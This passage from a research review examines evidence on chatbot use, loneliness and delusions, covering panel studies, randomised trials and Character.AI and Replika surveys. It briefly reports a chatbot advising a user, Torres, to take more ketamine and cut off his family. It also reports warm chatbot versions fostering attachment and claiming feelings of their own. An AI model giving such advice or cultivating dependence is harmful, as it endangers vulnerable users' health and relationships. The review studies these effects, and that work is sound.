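The case of Torres, one of the two men Chandra and colleagues mention, shows how isolation can result from chatbot use. He was an accountant with no history of mental illness who started using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The loss of contact came after the delusion had begun and may have helped to maintain it. Isolation would be a mediator here, whatever his social life was like before.

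The published cases can't show whether isolated people are at higher risk. Doctors are more likely to write up a surprising patient, such as a successful student with no psychiatric history, than a withdrawn young man whose illness follows a familiar course. Families bring many patients to hospital, so someone with no family nearby may never reach a doctor who could publish the case. Both biases would make isolation look less common than it is. But a doctor who expects chatbot users to be lonely may record withdrawal more carefully in them than in other patients.

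Dohnány and colleagues suggest that clinicians ask patients whether using a chatbot has led them to talk less to friends and family. Recording the answer would help identify isolation that developed during use. Clinicians would also need to ask how much contact the patient had with other people before using the chatbot, and ideally check this with someone who knew the patient then.

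## Companion use and loneliness over months and years

Loneliness is much more common than delusions, so researchers can study it by following ordinary chatbot users instead of waiting for cases. A single survey can show that people who confide in chatbots are lonelier than people who do not, but not whether the chatbots made them lonelier or they turned to chatbots because they were already lonely. Panel studies, which question the same people two or more times, can help to distinguish these explanations. The panels so far give reasonable evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots. The evidence that chatbots then make them lonelier is weaker, and any effect is probably small.

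### How panel studies separate cause from consequence

Researchers often analyse panel data with a cross-lagged panel model. With two surveys, it consists of two regressions, shown here without constants and error terms:

Loneliness at survey 2 = p(loneliness at survey 1) + q(use at survey 1)

Use at survey 2 = r(use at survey 1) + s(loneliness at survey 1)

The coefficients p and r show how stable loneliness and chatbot use are. If q is positive, among people who were equally lonely at the first survey, the heavier users were lonelier at the second. If s is positive, among people who used chatbots equally at first, the lonelier ones used them more later. A study that finds a positive s but not a positive q suggests that lonely people take up chatbots but that use doesn't make them lonelier.

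q can be positive even if chatbots have no effect. Suppose Anna usually scores 6 on a ten-point loneliness scale and talks to a chatbot every evening, while Ben usually scores 2 and rarely uses one. Anna has a good week before the first survey and Ben has a bad one, so both score 4. By the second survey they are back to 6 and 2. It looks as if two equally lonely people have diverged and the heavier user has become lonelier, but neither person's usual level of loneliness has changed. The noisier the measure of loneliness, the more often this happens.

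*Within-person reciprocal associations among physical activity, loneliness, and social anxiety in adolescence* notes that conventional cross-lagged models do not adequately separate stable differences between people from changes within a person. The study used a common remedy, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, which gives each person a stable average and analyses only the deviations from it. Applied to chatbot use, the model tests whether a person becomes lonelier than usual after using the chatbot more than usual. Lifelong shyness cannot produce such a result, because it is already part of the person's average. The model needs at least three surveys of the same people.

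It does not account for causes that change over time. If Anna loses her job in March, she may start talking to a chatbot that week and grow lonelier over the summer as she loses touch with her colleagues. Her chatbot use would come before the increase in loneliness without causing it.

Chatbot surveys several months apart could also miss short-lived effects. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (2026) followed 753 Finnish adults through six surveys. When people's internet use was more problematic than usual, they were also lonelier than usual in the same survey, but neither predicted a change in the other 6 or 12 months later. An effect that lasts a few weeks would produce this pattern, and so would a third factor that affects both at once.

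### Two measures of loneliness, two answers

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that half of the 2,149 participants lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. Of all participants, 979 completed all four surveys and 466 completed three.

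In each survey, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months. Social purposes included advice on life decisions as well as regular conversation and companionship, so someone who asked ChatGPT whether to change jobs could count as a social user. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use each time, and the average frequency did not change significantly over the year.

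Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated participants had felt from other people over the same four months, and with a broader measure of social connection. Despite its wording, the single question measures loneliness, not social isolation.

With the single question, people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. With the broader measure, low connection again predicted more use, but use did not significantly predict lower connection. The finding that more use predicts later isolation therefore depends on one question.

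In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by saying that emotional isolation is a feeling that can change within months, whereas social connection is closer to a stable self-image. Dunn would expect chatbots to have a fairly subtle effect that shows up in the feeling first. This is plausible, since a woman who spends a few more evenings a week with a chatbot may feel more cut off after a few months but still describe herself as someone with good friends.

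The example of Anna and Ben suggests that the difference between the two measures may come from measurement error. A single question is usually noisier than a scale, so adjusting for the earlier answer removes less of the earlier loneliness. If somebody's answer understates how lonely they were in January, their heavy chatbot use that month may reflect the loneliness the answer missed, and it will then seem to predict their loneliness in May. A more reliable measure reduces this problem, which fits the absence of a clear effect on the broader measure.

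It is also possible that the two results do not really differ. One estimate can be statistically significant and another not, even when the two are close. Showing that chatbots affect emotional isolation more than connection would require comparing the estimates directly.

Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. An exploratory analysis gives researchers more freedom to choose models and measures after seeing the data, which makes chance findings more likely. Researchers should therefore test the single-question result in a new panel, using a method fixed in advance.

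Folk and Dunn also asked participants about major life events. Those who went through a breakup tended to feel less connected four months later but did not use chatbots more. This is slightly surprising if losing company leads people to use chatbots, although probably few participants broke up in any one interval.

### A panel that points the other way

Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed 1,200 students in China three times in one semester, about eight weeks apart. The surveys measured how much students felt supported by chatbots, with items such as feeling cared for, rather than chatbot use.

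Students who felt more supported at the second survey were less lonely at the third. Students one standard deviation higher on support were 0.17 standard deviations lower on loneliness (β = −0.17), or about 0.9 points on a scale from 8 to 32. Between the first and second surveys, the association was weaker and not statistically significant (β = −0.04).

But feeling supported by a chatbot also predicted more social anxiety in both intervals (β = 0.16 each time), which in turn predicted more loneliness. Someone who gets used to a chatbot that never judges them may find it harder to face people. Anxious students may also value chatbots more in the first place. Hu did not measure time spent with people, so the result is not direct evidence that chatbots displaced it.

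The lower loneliness does not necessarily contradict Folk and Dunn's findings. Someone can use a chatbot every night and get little support from it, and students who find chatbots supportive may be better at finding support generally. Hu tried to separate such stable differences between students from change within each student using a random-intercept model, but the model did not converge.

There are other reasons for caution. The coefficient for loneliness nearly doubled, from −0.09 to −0.17, when Hu adjusted for depressive symptoms and support from real people, so it depends heavily on the choice of adjustments. The reported depression figures are also hard to reconcile, because the share of students above the usual cut-off rose from 55% at the second survey to 73% at the third while the average score barely moved (from 12.39 to 12.45).

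### A year on Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Americans who already used the companion chatbot Character.AI, and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. They measured intensity of use (including daily time and how much a user would miss the chatbots), use for companionship, and willingness to disclose personal matters. Their well-being score averaged six items, only one of which was about feeling lonely. The others covered life satisfaction, good and bad moods, belonging and support.

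Chatbot use tended to become more personal. People who used Character.AI more intensively at the start used it more for companionship (β = 0.32) and disclosed more (β = 0.28) a year later. Among the 331 people still using chatbots at the follow-up, the number who described their relationship with them in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Some companionship use therefore develops over time, and cannot all be explained by lonely people seeking out a companion at the start. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) examined a similar process over a month of weekly sessions with a new chatbot, but it tracked people's perceptions of the chatbot, not their loneliness.

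After adjustment for earlier well-being, none of the three aspects of use at the start had a significant direct association with well-being a year later (the coefficient for intensity was −0.03). At the follow-up, however, more intensive use was associated with lower well-being (β = −0.08, 95% interval −0.14 to −0.01).

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as an indirect effect in which early use leads to continued use, which lowers well-being. For intensity, the indirect effect was −0.03, and adding it to the direct coefficient gives a total of about −0.06. The total is a fairer estimate of what early use predicts, because the direct coefficient leaves out anything that works through continued use. It is still very small: someone one standard deviation above average on intensity at the start would be about 0.06 standard deviations lower on well-being a year later.

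The researchers also checked whether the results depended on when they measured use. They estimated use between the surveys by averaging the first and second measurements with different weights. The association with well-being was always negative, but it weakened as they gave more weight to the first measurement. It was therefore strongest when use and well-being came from the same survey, which makes it weaker evidence that one leads to the other.

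About 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the platform that recruited them. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to come back, so heavy users who were doing well are probably underrepresented. Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adds a term based on it to the models. The correction helps with differences the first survey recorded, but it may not account for later events, such as a new relationship that leaves someone no time for chatbots or surveys.

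### Do chatbots displace time with people?

At the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues also asked how much time participants had spent with others in person each day over the past week. More intensive chatbot use was associated with less in-person time (β = −0.17, −0.27 to −0.08), and more in-person time was associated with higher well-being (β = 0.14). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect association of about −0.02. The results for companionship use and disclosure were similar.

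This fits the social displacement hypothesis but does not show that displacement happened. The first survey did not ask about time in person, so it cannot show whether participants' contact had fallen. Some may have seen few people for years. Others may have turned to Character.AI for company after losing contact, which would produce the same −0.17. The question also counted time with coworkers and classmates, so a participant who had lost an office job would report less contact and might have more free time for chatbots.

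These alternatives are harder to rule out because the statistical model's equation for time spent with others in person doesn't directly adjust for well-being at the start. It adjusts for age, gender, relationship status and how long someone had used the chatbot, and includes a correction for dropout. People who were already unhappy may have both withdrawn from others and used chatbots more.

Even if the direction is right, displacement explains less than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They write in their abstract that lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" the link between chatbot use and well-being. For intensity of use, however, the indirect coefficient through time in person was about −0.02 and the remaining direct coefficient was −0.06, so time in person accounts for only about 30% of the total. The direct coefficient was no longer statistically significant, but that does not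 show it was zero. Among the 331 continuing users, it was −0.11 and still significant.

In-person conversation was also declining before modern chatbots existed. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis by Valeria Pfeifer and a colleague of 22 studies in which more than 2,000 people carried recorders that captured short samples of their day. Between 2005 and 2019, the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year, or about 28% in total. Contact may also be falling among people who don't use chatbots, so a panel study that found a decline among chatbot users would need a comparison group.

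Interviews give clearer examples of displacement, though they cannot show how common it is. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, interviewed 18 users of companion chatbots. One young woman with a partner no longer saw the need for friends and felt that "Replika is enough for me." She had tried to put human connection first but usually ended up in bed talking to the chatbot. By contrast, another participant, whose conversations with a friend kept fizzling out, practised on a character that resembled her, which helped him work out what to say. The researchers recruited through online groups for companion users, so they were unlikely to meet people who had tried a companion briefly and gone back to their friends.

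### Replika users on Reddit

The larger part of Yuan and colleagues' study used Reddit posts instead of surveys. They searched the largest Replika forum for people who wrote "my Replika" or "my Rep", then collected everything these people had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post or comment in any Replika forum. The final analysis compared 1,984 of these people with three groups: users of forums about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, users of forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who had not posted about AI.

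The researchers estimated each person's probability of being a Replika poster from their activity, vocabulary and signs of distress in the first year, and compared people with similar probabilities. They then used a difference-in-differences analysis, which subtracts a comparison group's change from the change among Replika posters. They used language classifiers to identify posts that showed signs of loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. The table shows the extra change among Replika posters, apparently in percentage points of posts. All nine estimates were statistically significant.

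| Signs in posts | Compared with chatbot forums | Compared with voice-assistant forums | Compared with no AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Depression | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

The agreement across three comparison groups is a strength, especially because other results depended on the group. Posting frequency, for example, rose relative to the voice-assistant group but fell relative to the other two. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* calls the study one of the first long-term causal examinations of AI companions and says the findings do not settle whether relying on AI for emotional support is beneficial or harmful.

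The causal claim is hard to accept because Yuan and colleagues date the start of use from a person's first appearance in a Replika forum, which may come months after they installed the app. Some people may have joined the forum because they were upset. The paper mentions that Replika's abrupt removal of its erotic role-play feature distressed many users, and someone who first posted to complain about it would appear to have become distressed after starting to use Replika.

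Life events could have a similar effect. Interviewees often said that they had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or a breakup. If a man's marriage ends in May and he joins a Replika forum in June, he was married for eleven months of his "before" year and divorced for all of his "after" year. Difference-in-differences assumes that, without Replika, his posts would have changed in the same way as the comparison group's, but members of that group had no such reason to become lonelier. Yuan and colleagues report that they checked this assumption, but similar trends in earlier months cannot rule out a sudden event just before the starting date.

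The forum may also change what people write. People discuss loneliness and relationships in Replika forums, and only the "after" year can include posts made there, possibly hundreds of them. Unless the analysis excludes those posts, signs of loneliness could increase simply because someone started posting in the forum. The classifiers were also about 90% accurate on test posts, so their errors could affect differences of around half a percentage point.

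The group averages raise another doubt. Yuan and colleagues list a change in loneliness of 0.03 for the Replika posters and of −0.43, −0.47 and −0.30 for the comparison groups. If these are year-to-year changes, as they appear to be, loneliness barely changed among Replika posters, and most of the gap arose because the comparison groups became less lonely.

Matching can create this pattern. To be matched with Replika posters, people in the comparison groups must have written unusually lonely posts in the first year. Some of them were probably having a bad year and returned to normal in the next. The Replika posters may have been people whose loneliness lasts longer, or Replika may have stopped them from recovering. The data are consistent with both explanations.

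### How much could reverse causation explain?

Reverse causation could explain the whole association in the Character.AI study. The link between intensity and well-being at the follow-up is only −0.08, and the model has no path from earlier well-being to later use. A rough calculation, based on how much variation the models leave unexplained, suggests that in standard-deviation units, an unexpected one-point drop in well-being would have to raise intensity by only about 0.15 to produce the whole link. An effect of that size is plausible, since people have reasons to spend more time with a chatbot during a bad year.

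Reverse causation and the events that lead people to Replika could also explain all of the Reddit study's results. The results were consistent across comparison groups, but that does little to rule out these explanations, because none of the groups consisted of people looking for a companion.

Folk and Dunn's single-question result is harder to dismiss, because the increase in use came before the increase in loneliness. Reverse causation could still contribute through noise in answers to the question, and an event such as losing a job could cause both increases. But chatbot use may well cause part of the association. Hu's finding of lower loneliness does not fit simple reverse causation, since lonely students seeking comfort from chatbots would tend to link chatbot use with higher loneliness.

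Most of the link between companionship use and loneliness therefore probably comes from who uses chatbots and when they start. A small harmful effect remains plausible, as does a vicious circle in which loneliness and chatbot use increase each other, but small effects would make this circle weak. If one extra standard deviation of loneliness raised chatbot use by 0.1 standard deviations four months later, and each standard deviation of use raised loneliness by 0.05 four months after that, one full cycle would add only 0.005 standard deviations of loneliness. These figures are invented, but they are similar in size to the coefficients in the Character.AI study. The effects would have to be many times larger to keep the average user in a cycle of worsening loneliness, although a few people could react much more strongly than the average suggests.

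## Randomised trials of chatbot companionship

Randomised trials assign people to use a chatbot or not by chance, so the groups should be about equally lonely at the start and similar in other ways. A clear difference at the end is therefore probably an effect of the chatbot. Panel studies are harder to interpret because people choose how much to use a chatbot, and lonely people may choose to use it more. In the trials so far, people usually felt less lonely just after talking to a companion chatbot, but most trials lasting two to four weeks found no clear change in average loneliness.

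### Relief after a conversation

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, ran several experiments with a chatbot they had built on OpenAI's models. In one, adults recruited online spent 15 minutes talking to the chatbot, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group talked to the chatbot but believed it was a person. Participants rated how lonely they felt at that moment, both before and after, on the three-item UCLA scale, here scored out of 100.

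| Activity for 15 minutes | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot presented as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a conversation with a stranger. Its advantage over YouTube is less certain, because loneliness also fell in the YouTube group, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064). The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the survey, but the results were similar with these people included. The large drop among people who thought the chatbot was human was measured only in the 37% who believed the deception, so that group was no longer randomly assigned.

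In the next experiment, participants talked to a GPT-4 version of the chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only answered the loneliness questions each day. Of the 826 people in the two groups, 676 completed all seven days. Loneliness averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it. Scores after conversations were about 5.5 points lower than the control group's (p = 0.015, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 10 points). In the chatbot group 23% dropped out, compared with 14% of the control group. This could exaggerate the benefit if people who disliked the chatbot left, but including the dropouts gave similar results.

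The scores before each conversation are a better guide to whether the relief lasted. The control group averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on days 2, 3 and 5. The chatbot group's average of 36.6 before conversations is no lower overall, so little of the relief seems to have lasted until the next day. Loneliness declined over the week in both groups. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that participants may have found the daily questions themselves caring. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), describes the benefit as "momentary reductions in loneliness after use", which is a more accurate summary of the data than the title.

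A third experiment, with 1,381 people, tested which features of a chatbot reduce loneliness. A caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points in 15 minutes. An assistant told to stay formal and unemotional lowered it by 2.1 points, and a chatbot that could only help with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar had no measurable effect. The companion lowered loneliness by 6.6 points more than the assistant did, with an interval of roughly 4 to 9. Feeling heard explained more of the reduction than the chatbot's conversational skill did. However, the unemotional assistant was an artificial comparison, because people who confide in ChatGPT generally get a warmer response.

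People who rate their loneliness before and after talking to a friendly chatbot can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which participants rated their loneliness only afterwards, and the benefit remained. This makes it less likely that people had reported an improvement only because the first rating prompted them to.

### Two or three weeks of daily use

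Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested a commercial companion over a longer period in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 adults to talk to Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent in screenshots as proof and completed their task on an average of 6.6 days a week. The final analysis included 78 people from the Replika group and 77 from the word-game group.

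The groups did not differ significantly on the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale or on a social health scale, which covers things such as belonging to a community. The trial had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, but with so few people it could easily have missed a smaller one. The result therefore does not rule out a modest benefit or harm.

One difference was that Replika users reported a greater wish for company, support and someone to talk to than the word-game group on days 7 and 14 (1.95 against 1.46 on day 7, on a scale from 1 to 5). By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. It is unclear whether this was good or bad for Replika users. Talking to Replika may have encouraged them to seek company, or it may have reminded them of something it could not provide. The word games may also have distracted the other group from thinking about company.

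Participants' opinions of the chatbot's effects were not a reliable measure of those effects. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to say that it had helped their relationships with other people, but seeing it as humanlike was not related to their scores on the social health scale. People who attributed more of a mind to the word games also reported larger effects on their social lives, although a game like Wordle is unlikely to have had much effect on them.

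Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot with human company in *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot*. They recruited 296 first-semester university students and assigned them to one of three daily activities for two weeks. One group texted another first-year student, one texted a chatbot called Sam, and one wrote a single sentence about their day. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini and had instructions to listen, validate feelings and remember earlier conversations. The students completed the UCLA scale before the trial and on day 15.

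Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Only the peer group's fall was statistically significant. The trial makes a large advantage for the chatbot over the journal unlikely, but with only about 100 students per group, it does not prove that the two had exactly the same effect.

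UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students felt less negative after chatting with the chatbot, Sam, than after writing in the journal. Interviewed by Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li compares Sam to a "digital painkiller". Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students expressed less empathy to Sam than to each other. Li and colleagues suggest that people may need to give support as well as receive it, though the trial did not test this directly. A fellow student can also offer contact in person, for example by inviting someone to a party.

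After the trial, the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week. A third of the human pairs kept talking, compared with 14% of the students with Sam and 3% of those with the journal. About a third of the pairs also exchanged contact details.

The comparison slightly favoured the human partners, because the pairs met briefly in person before texting. Petrova (2026) also points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that most of the students were not very lonely at the start. This left less room for any activity to help, although the peer group still improved.

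### Warmer and cooler chatbots

Two larger trials assigned people to different kinds of chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used GPT-4o for about five minutes a day. The researchers assigned them to nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. All nine groups used a chatbot, so the trial had no control group without one.

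Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. Each mode had only about 327 participants, so the trial could have missed a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Some news coverage still describes the first version of the paper, which reported early benefits in some conditions, but the revised version no longer supports that claim.

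The largest trial comes from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B that showed different degrees of relationship-seeking behaviour. The trial also randomised whether participants discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the trial.

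The researchers varied the model's warmth with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it writes. They could set its strength anywhere on a scale. At the top setting, the model joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while at the bottom it was cold and formal. They estimate that a typical model released in 2025 falls between the neutral and moderately warm settings.

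The researchers measured loneliness, social connection, depression, anxiety and general well-being before and after the month, and combined these into an emotional health score and a social health score. The social score mixes the UCLA loneliness items with the Lubben scale, so it does not separate loneliness from isolation. The table shows the difference between people assigned to warm versions and those assigned to cold ones.

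| Outcome | Warm minus cold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mood after a conversation (points out of 100) | 2.5 | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future (points out of 100) | 5.8 | 3.2 to 8.5 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Social health (standard deviations) | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |

Given these narrow intervals, a month with a warm chatbot instead of a cold one is unlikely to have changed average emotional health by more than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. The boost to mood also shrank over the month. Warm versions were initially 11 points more engaging than cold ones, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session.

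People who used warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, and this sadness increased over the month even as they felt less understood. Kirk and colleagues used a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it, and classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one extra person fell into this group for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. This classification is based on people's ratings over a month and is not a diagnosis of dependence.

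The topic of conversation had a small effect. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (−0.06 standard deviations, −0.11 to −0.01). To find out whether personal conversations did harm or only lacked a benefit that political ones had, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once, a month earlier. Compared with those people, emotional health was about the same in the personal group and about 0.09 standard deviations better in the political group. This suggests a missing benefit rather than harm, but people were not randomly assigned to the one-conversation study. The paper's interval for the 0.09 estimate (0.08 to 0.25) is also oddly lopsided and may contain an error.

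### Why the results can all be true

Researchers can correctly find either a benefit or no benefit from the same chatbot use, depending on when they measure loneliness. Suppose a man scores 40 for loneliness every evening, drops to 34 after chatting and is back at 40 the next day. Questioning him after each conversation will show a benefit every time, while questioning him only before and after the month will show none. The week-long trial by De Freitas and colleagues shows almost this pattern. Li and colleagues found that mood improved on the day, but loneliness had not fallen after two weeks.

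The questions differ as well as the timing. A state measure records how lonely someone feels now, whereas the usual versions of the UCLA scale record how often they feel that way. Someone who gets two hours of relief a week may reasonably give the same answer to the second kind of question as before. Temporary relief can still be worth having, but it isn't evidence that someone's relationships have become more satisfying.

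The measured benefit also depends on the comparison group. In the 15-minute experiment, the chatbot lowered loneliness by 11.7 points relative to doing nothing and by 3.7 points relative to YouTube, but slightly less than a conversation with another participant did. A chatbot may help someone a lot if they would otherwise sit alone with their thoughts, but probably offers no gain if they would otherwise phone a friend. The week-long trial compared the chatbot with a short questionnaire, which is one reason its results look better than those of the longer trials, which used journals and word games as comparisons.

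*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) is an exception to the lack of lasting effects. In this six-week trial, 486 American students either received an AI well-being app called Flourish or joined a waiting list. Loneliness fell in both groups as students settled into the semester, but it fell significantly faster among those with the app, so the app explains only part of their improvement. Comparing the app with a waiting list favours the app, because students on the list have nothing new to do and know they are missing out. Flourish is also designed to improve well-being, so the results may not apply to a chatbot designed to be a friend.

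The two largest trials were narrower tests because they compared people who all used a chatbot. If every version made people a little lonelier, Fang and colleagues could still have found no difference between them, and the same is true of the warm and cold versions in the British trial. These results suggest that adjusting a chatbot's voice or warmth has little effect on average loneliness over a month, but they do not show that the average user would be equally lonely without a chatbot.

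No trial has yet reproduced the everyday choice many users face between a chatbot and sleep, television or dinner with a friend. Trials also assign people to a chatbot they may not want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which includes data from the MIT and OpenAI trial, argues that choice itself matters. If so, trials that assign chatbot use could underestimate the benefit to people who seek a chatbot out.

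### Time spent was not randomised

The most widely reported result from the MIT and OpenAI trial is that participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, spent less time with other people, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use, whichever group they were in. This result is correlational, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because Fang and colleagues randomised only the type of chatbot and conversation and let participants decide how long to talk.

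The finding therefore has the same weakness as the panel studies, and it covers only four weeks. If a participant's flatmate moved out in the first week, for example, living alone could explain both her loneliness and her heavier use of the chatbot.

Voluntary use can also make a chatbot look more helpful. In the week-long trial, participants who sent more messages had slightly larger drops in loneliness after a conversation (0.08 points per message, p = 0.046). Longer conversations may help more, or people may write more when a conversation is going well. Heavier use was associated with more relief in this trial and worse outcomes in another, but neither result shows what would happen if someone used a chatbot more.

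The "dose" that Kirk and colleagues randomised was the model's warmth. Moderately warm versions produced more attachment than very warm ones, which some people seem to have found off-putting. The number of conversations differed between their two studies, but they did not randomly assign people to one study or the other.

Researchers could instead assign people to different amounts of time, or randomise something that changes how much they use a chatbot. Suppose daily reminders raise average use from 10 to 15 minutes a day, and people who get them end up 0.5 points lonelier than those who don't. If the reminders affect loneliness only by increasing use, each extra minute a day added 0.5 / 5 = 0.1 points. Mendelian randomisation uses the same logic, with a gene in place of the reminder. It also has the same weakness, which here is that the reminders might affect loneliness directly, by making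 a lonely person feel cared for or pestered.

### Delusions and people at risk

Trials of this size provide almost no evidence about whether chatbots cause psychosis. Jongsma and colleagues found an incidence of 21.4 first episodes per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, a four-week trial with 2,028 participants would have about 0.03 cases on average. Even if chatbots multiplied the risk by ten, the most likely number of cases would still be zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the risk, researchers would need to follow about 110,000 people in each group for a year.

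Milder psychotic experiences are common enough to study in smaller samples, but none of these trials had them as a main outcome. The closest result comes from the British trial, where people who spent a month with a warm version of the chatbot came to believe slightly more strongly that AI is conscious (by 4.9 points out of 100). A single conversation had no such effect a month later. Believing that AI is conscious is not a delusion, and most participants still doubted it, but the result shows that repeated conversations can shift a belief.

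The trials involve far less use than the published cases of chatbot-associated delusions. Participants typically talked to the chatbot for five to fifteen minutes a day for at most a few weeks. In one of those cases, a student who came to believe he belonged to an international resistance movement had used ChatGPT intensively for eight weeks. Researchers could not ethically assign participants to such intensive use if they expected it to cause illness.

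People at high risk are probably scarce in these samples even where no rule excludes them. Guingrich and Graziano, for example, recruited people with good records on a research website and had them give two recorded interviews and upload screenshots of their daily activity. People who suspect strangers of watching them are unlikely to volunteer for this. Kirk and colleagues monitored participants' welfare throughout and caution that their general-population sample does not rule out serious harm to vulnerable users.

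An average can also hide harm to a minority of participants. Suppose a warm chatbot lowered the emotional health of 4% of participants by one standard deviation and had no effect on the rest. The group's average would fall by 0.04 standard deviations, which is within the interval the British trial reported for no effect.

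## Whether isolated users are affected differently

The averages could hide harm to isolated users. If the same use harms them more than it harms connected people, b3 in the interaction model should differ from zero. Few studies of chatbot users have estimated b3. The most direct estimate, from a survey of Character.AI users, is close to zero but too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction.

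### A survey of Character.AI users

In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 Americans who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its chatbots. Participants answered only once. The researchers later published the study in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026).

The researchers measured social networks with two questions from the Lubben scale, which asked how many relatives and how many friends participants felt at ease with and could talk to about private matters. The average score, 5.7 out of 12, corresponds to about two relatives and two friends. Because the questions are about confidants rather than contact, the study tests whether having few confidants matters, which is not quite the same as social isolation.

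Only 11.8% of participants (about 133 people) chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their most-used chatbot with a word such as "friend" or "partner". The researchers used these descriptions as a second measure of companionship use. For a third, they had language models classify 4,363 chat sessions that 244 participants donated.

In this sample, people with fewer confidants were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. The base rate was 12%, and the probability rose by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation decrease in network size (β = −0.03). They were also more willing to tell chatbots personal things (β = −0.11). However, they did not use chatbots more intensively (β = 0.01), and the donated chats showed no link between network size and companionship.

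Participants who mainly wanted companionship scored 0.48 points lower than other participants on a well-being scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap probably reflects their smaller social networks. In the preprint, the gap falls from 0.47 to 0.22 points in a model that adds network size, but that model also omits intensity of use, and the omission could explain some of the drop.

### Companionship use and the number of confidants

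The direct test of moderation is the interaction between companionship use and network size, estimated at 0.07 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.28, p = 0.51). Higher scores mean better well-being and larger networks, so a positive interaction would mean that companionship use is more strongly associated with lower well-being among people with fewer confidants.

In the preprint, companion users with average networks scored 0.22 points lower than other users. An interaction of 0.07 implies a gap of 0.29 points for people with networks one standard deviation below average and 0.15 points for those one above, which is a small difference. At the top of the interaction's interval, companion users with small networks would score 0.50 points lower than other users, while those with large networks would score slightly higher. At the bottom, the gap would be 0.08 points for people with small networks and 0.36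 points for those with large ones. The data are therefore compatible with a larger gap among people with small networks, a smaller one, or no difference.

The journal version nevertheless reports that the interaction passed an equivalence test. In such a test, researchers choose bounds within which an effect would be too small to matter, then check whether they can rule out anything larger. The bounds here were −0.10 and 0.10, so an interval that reaches 0.28 should fail easily.

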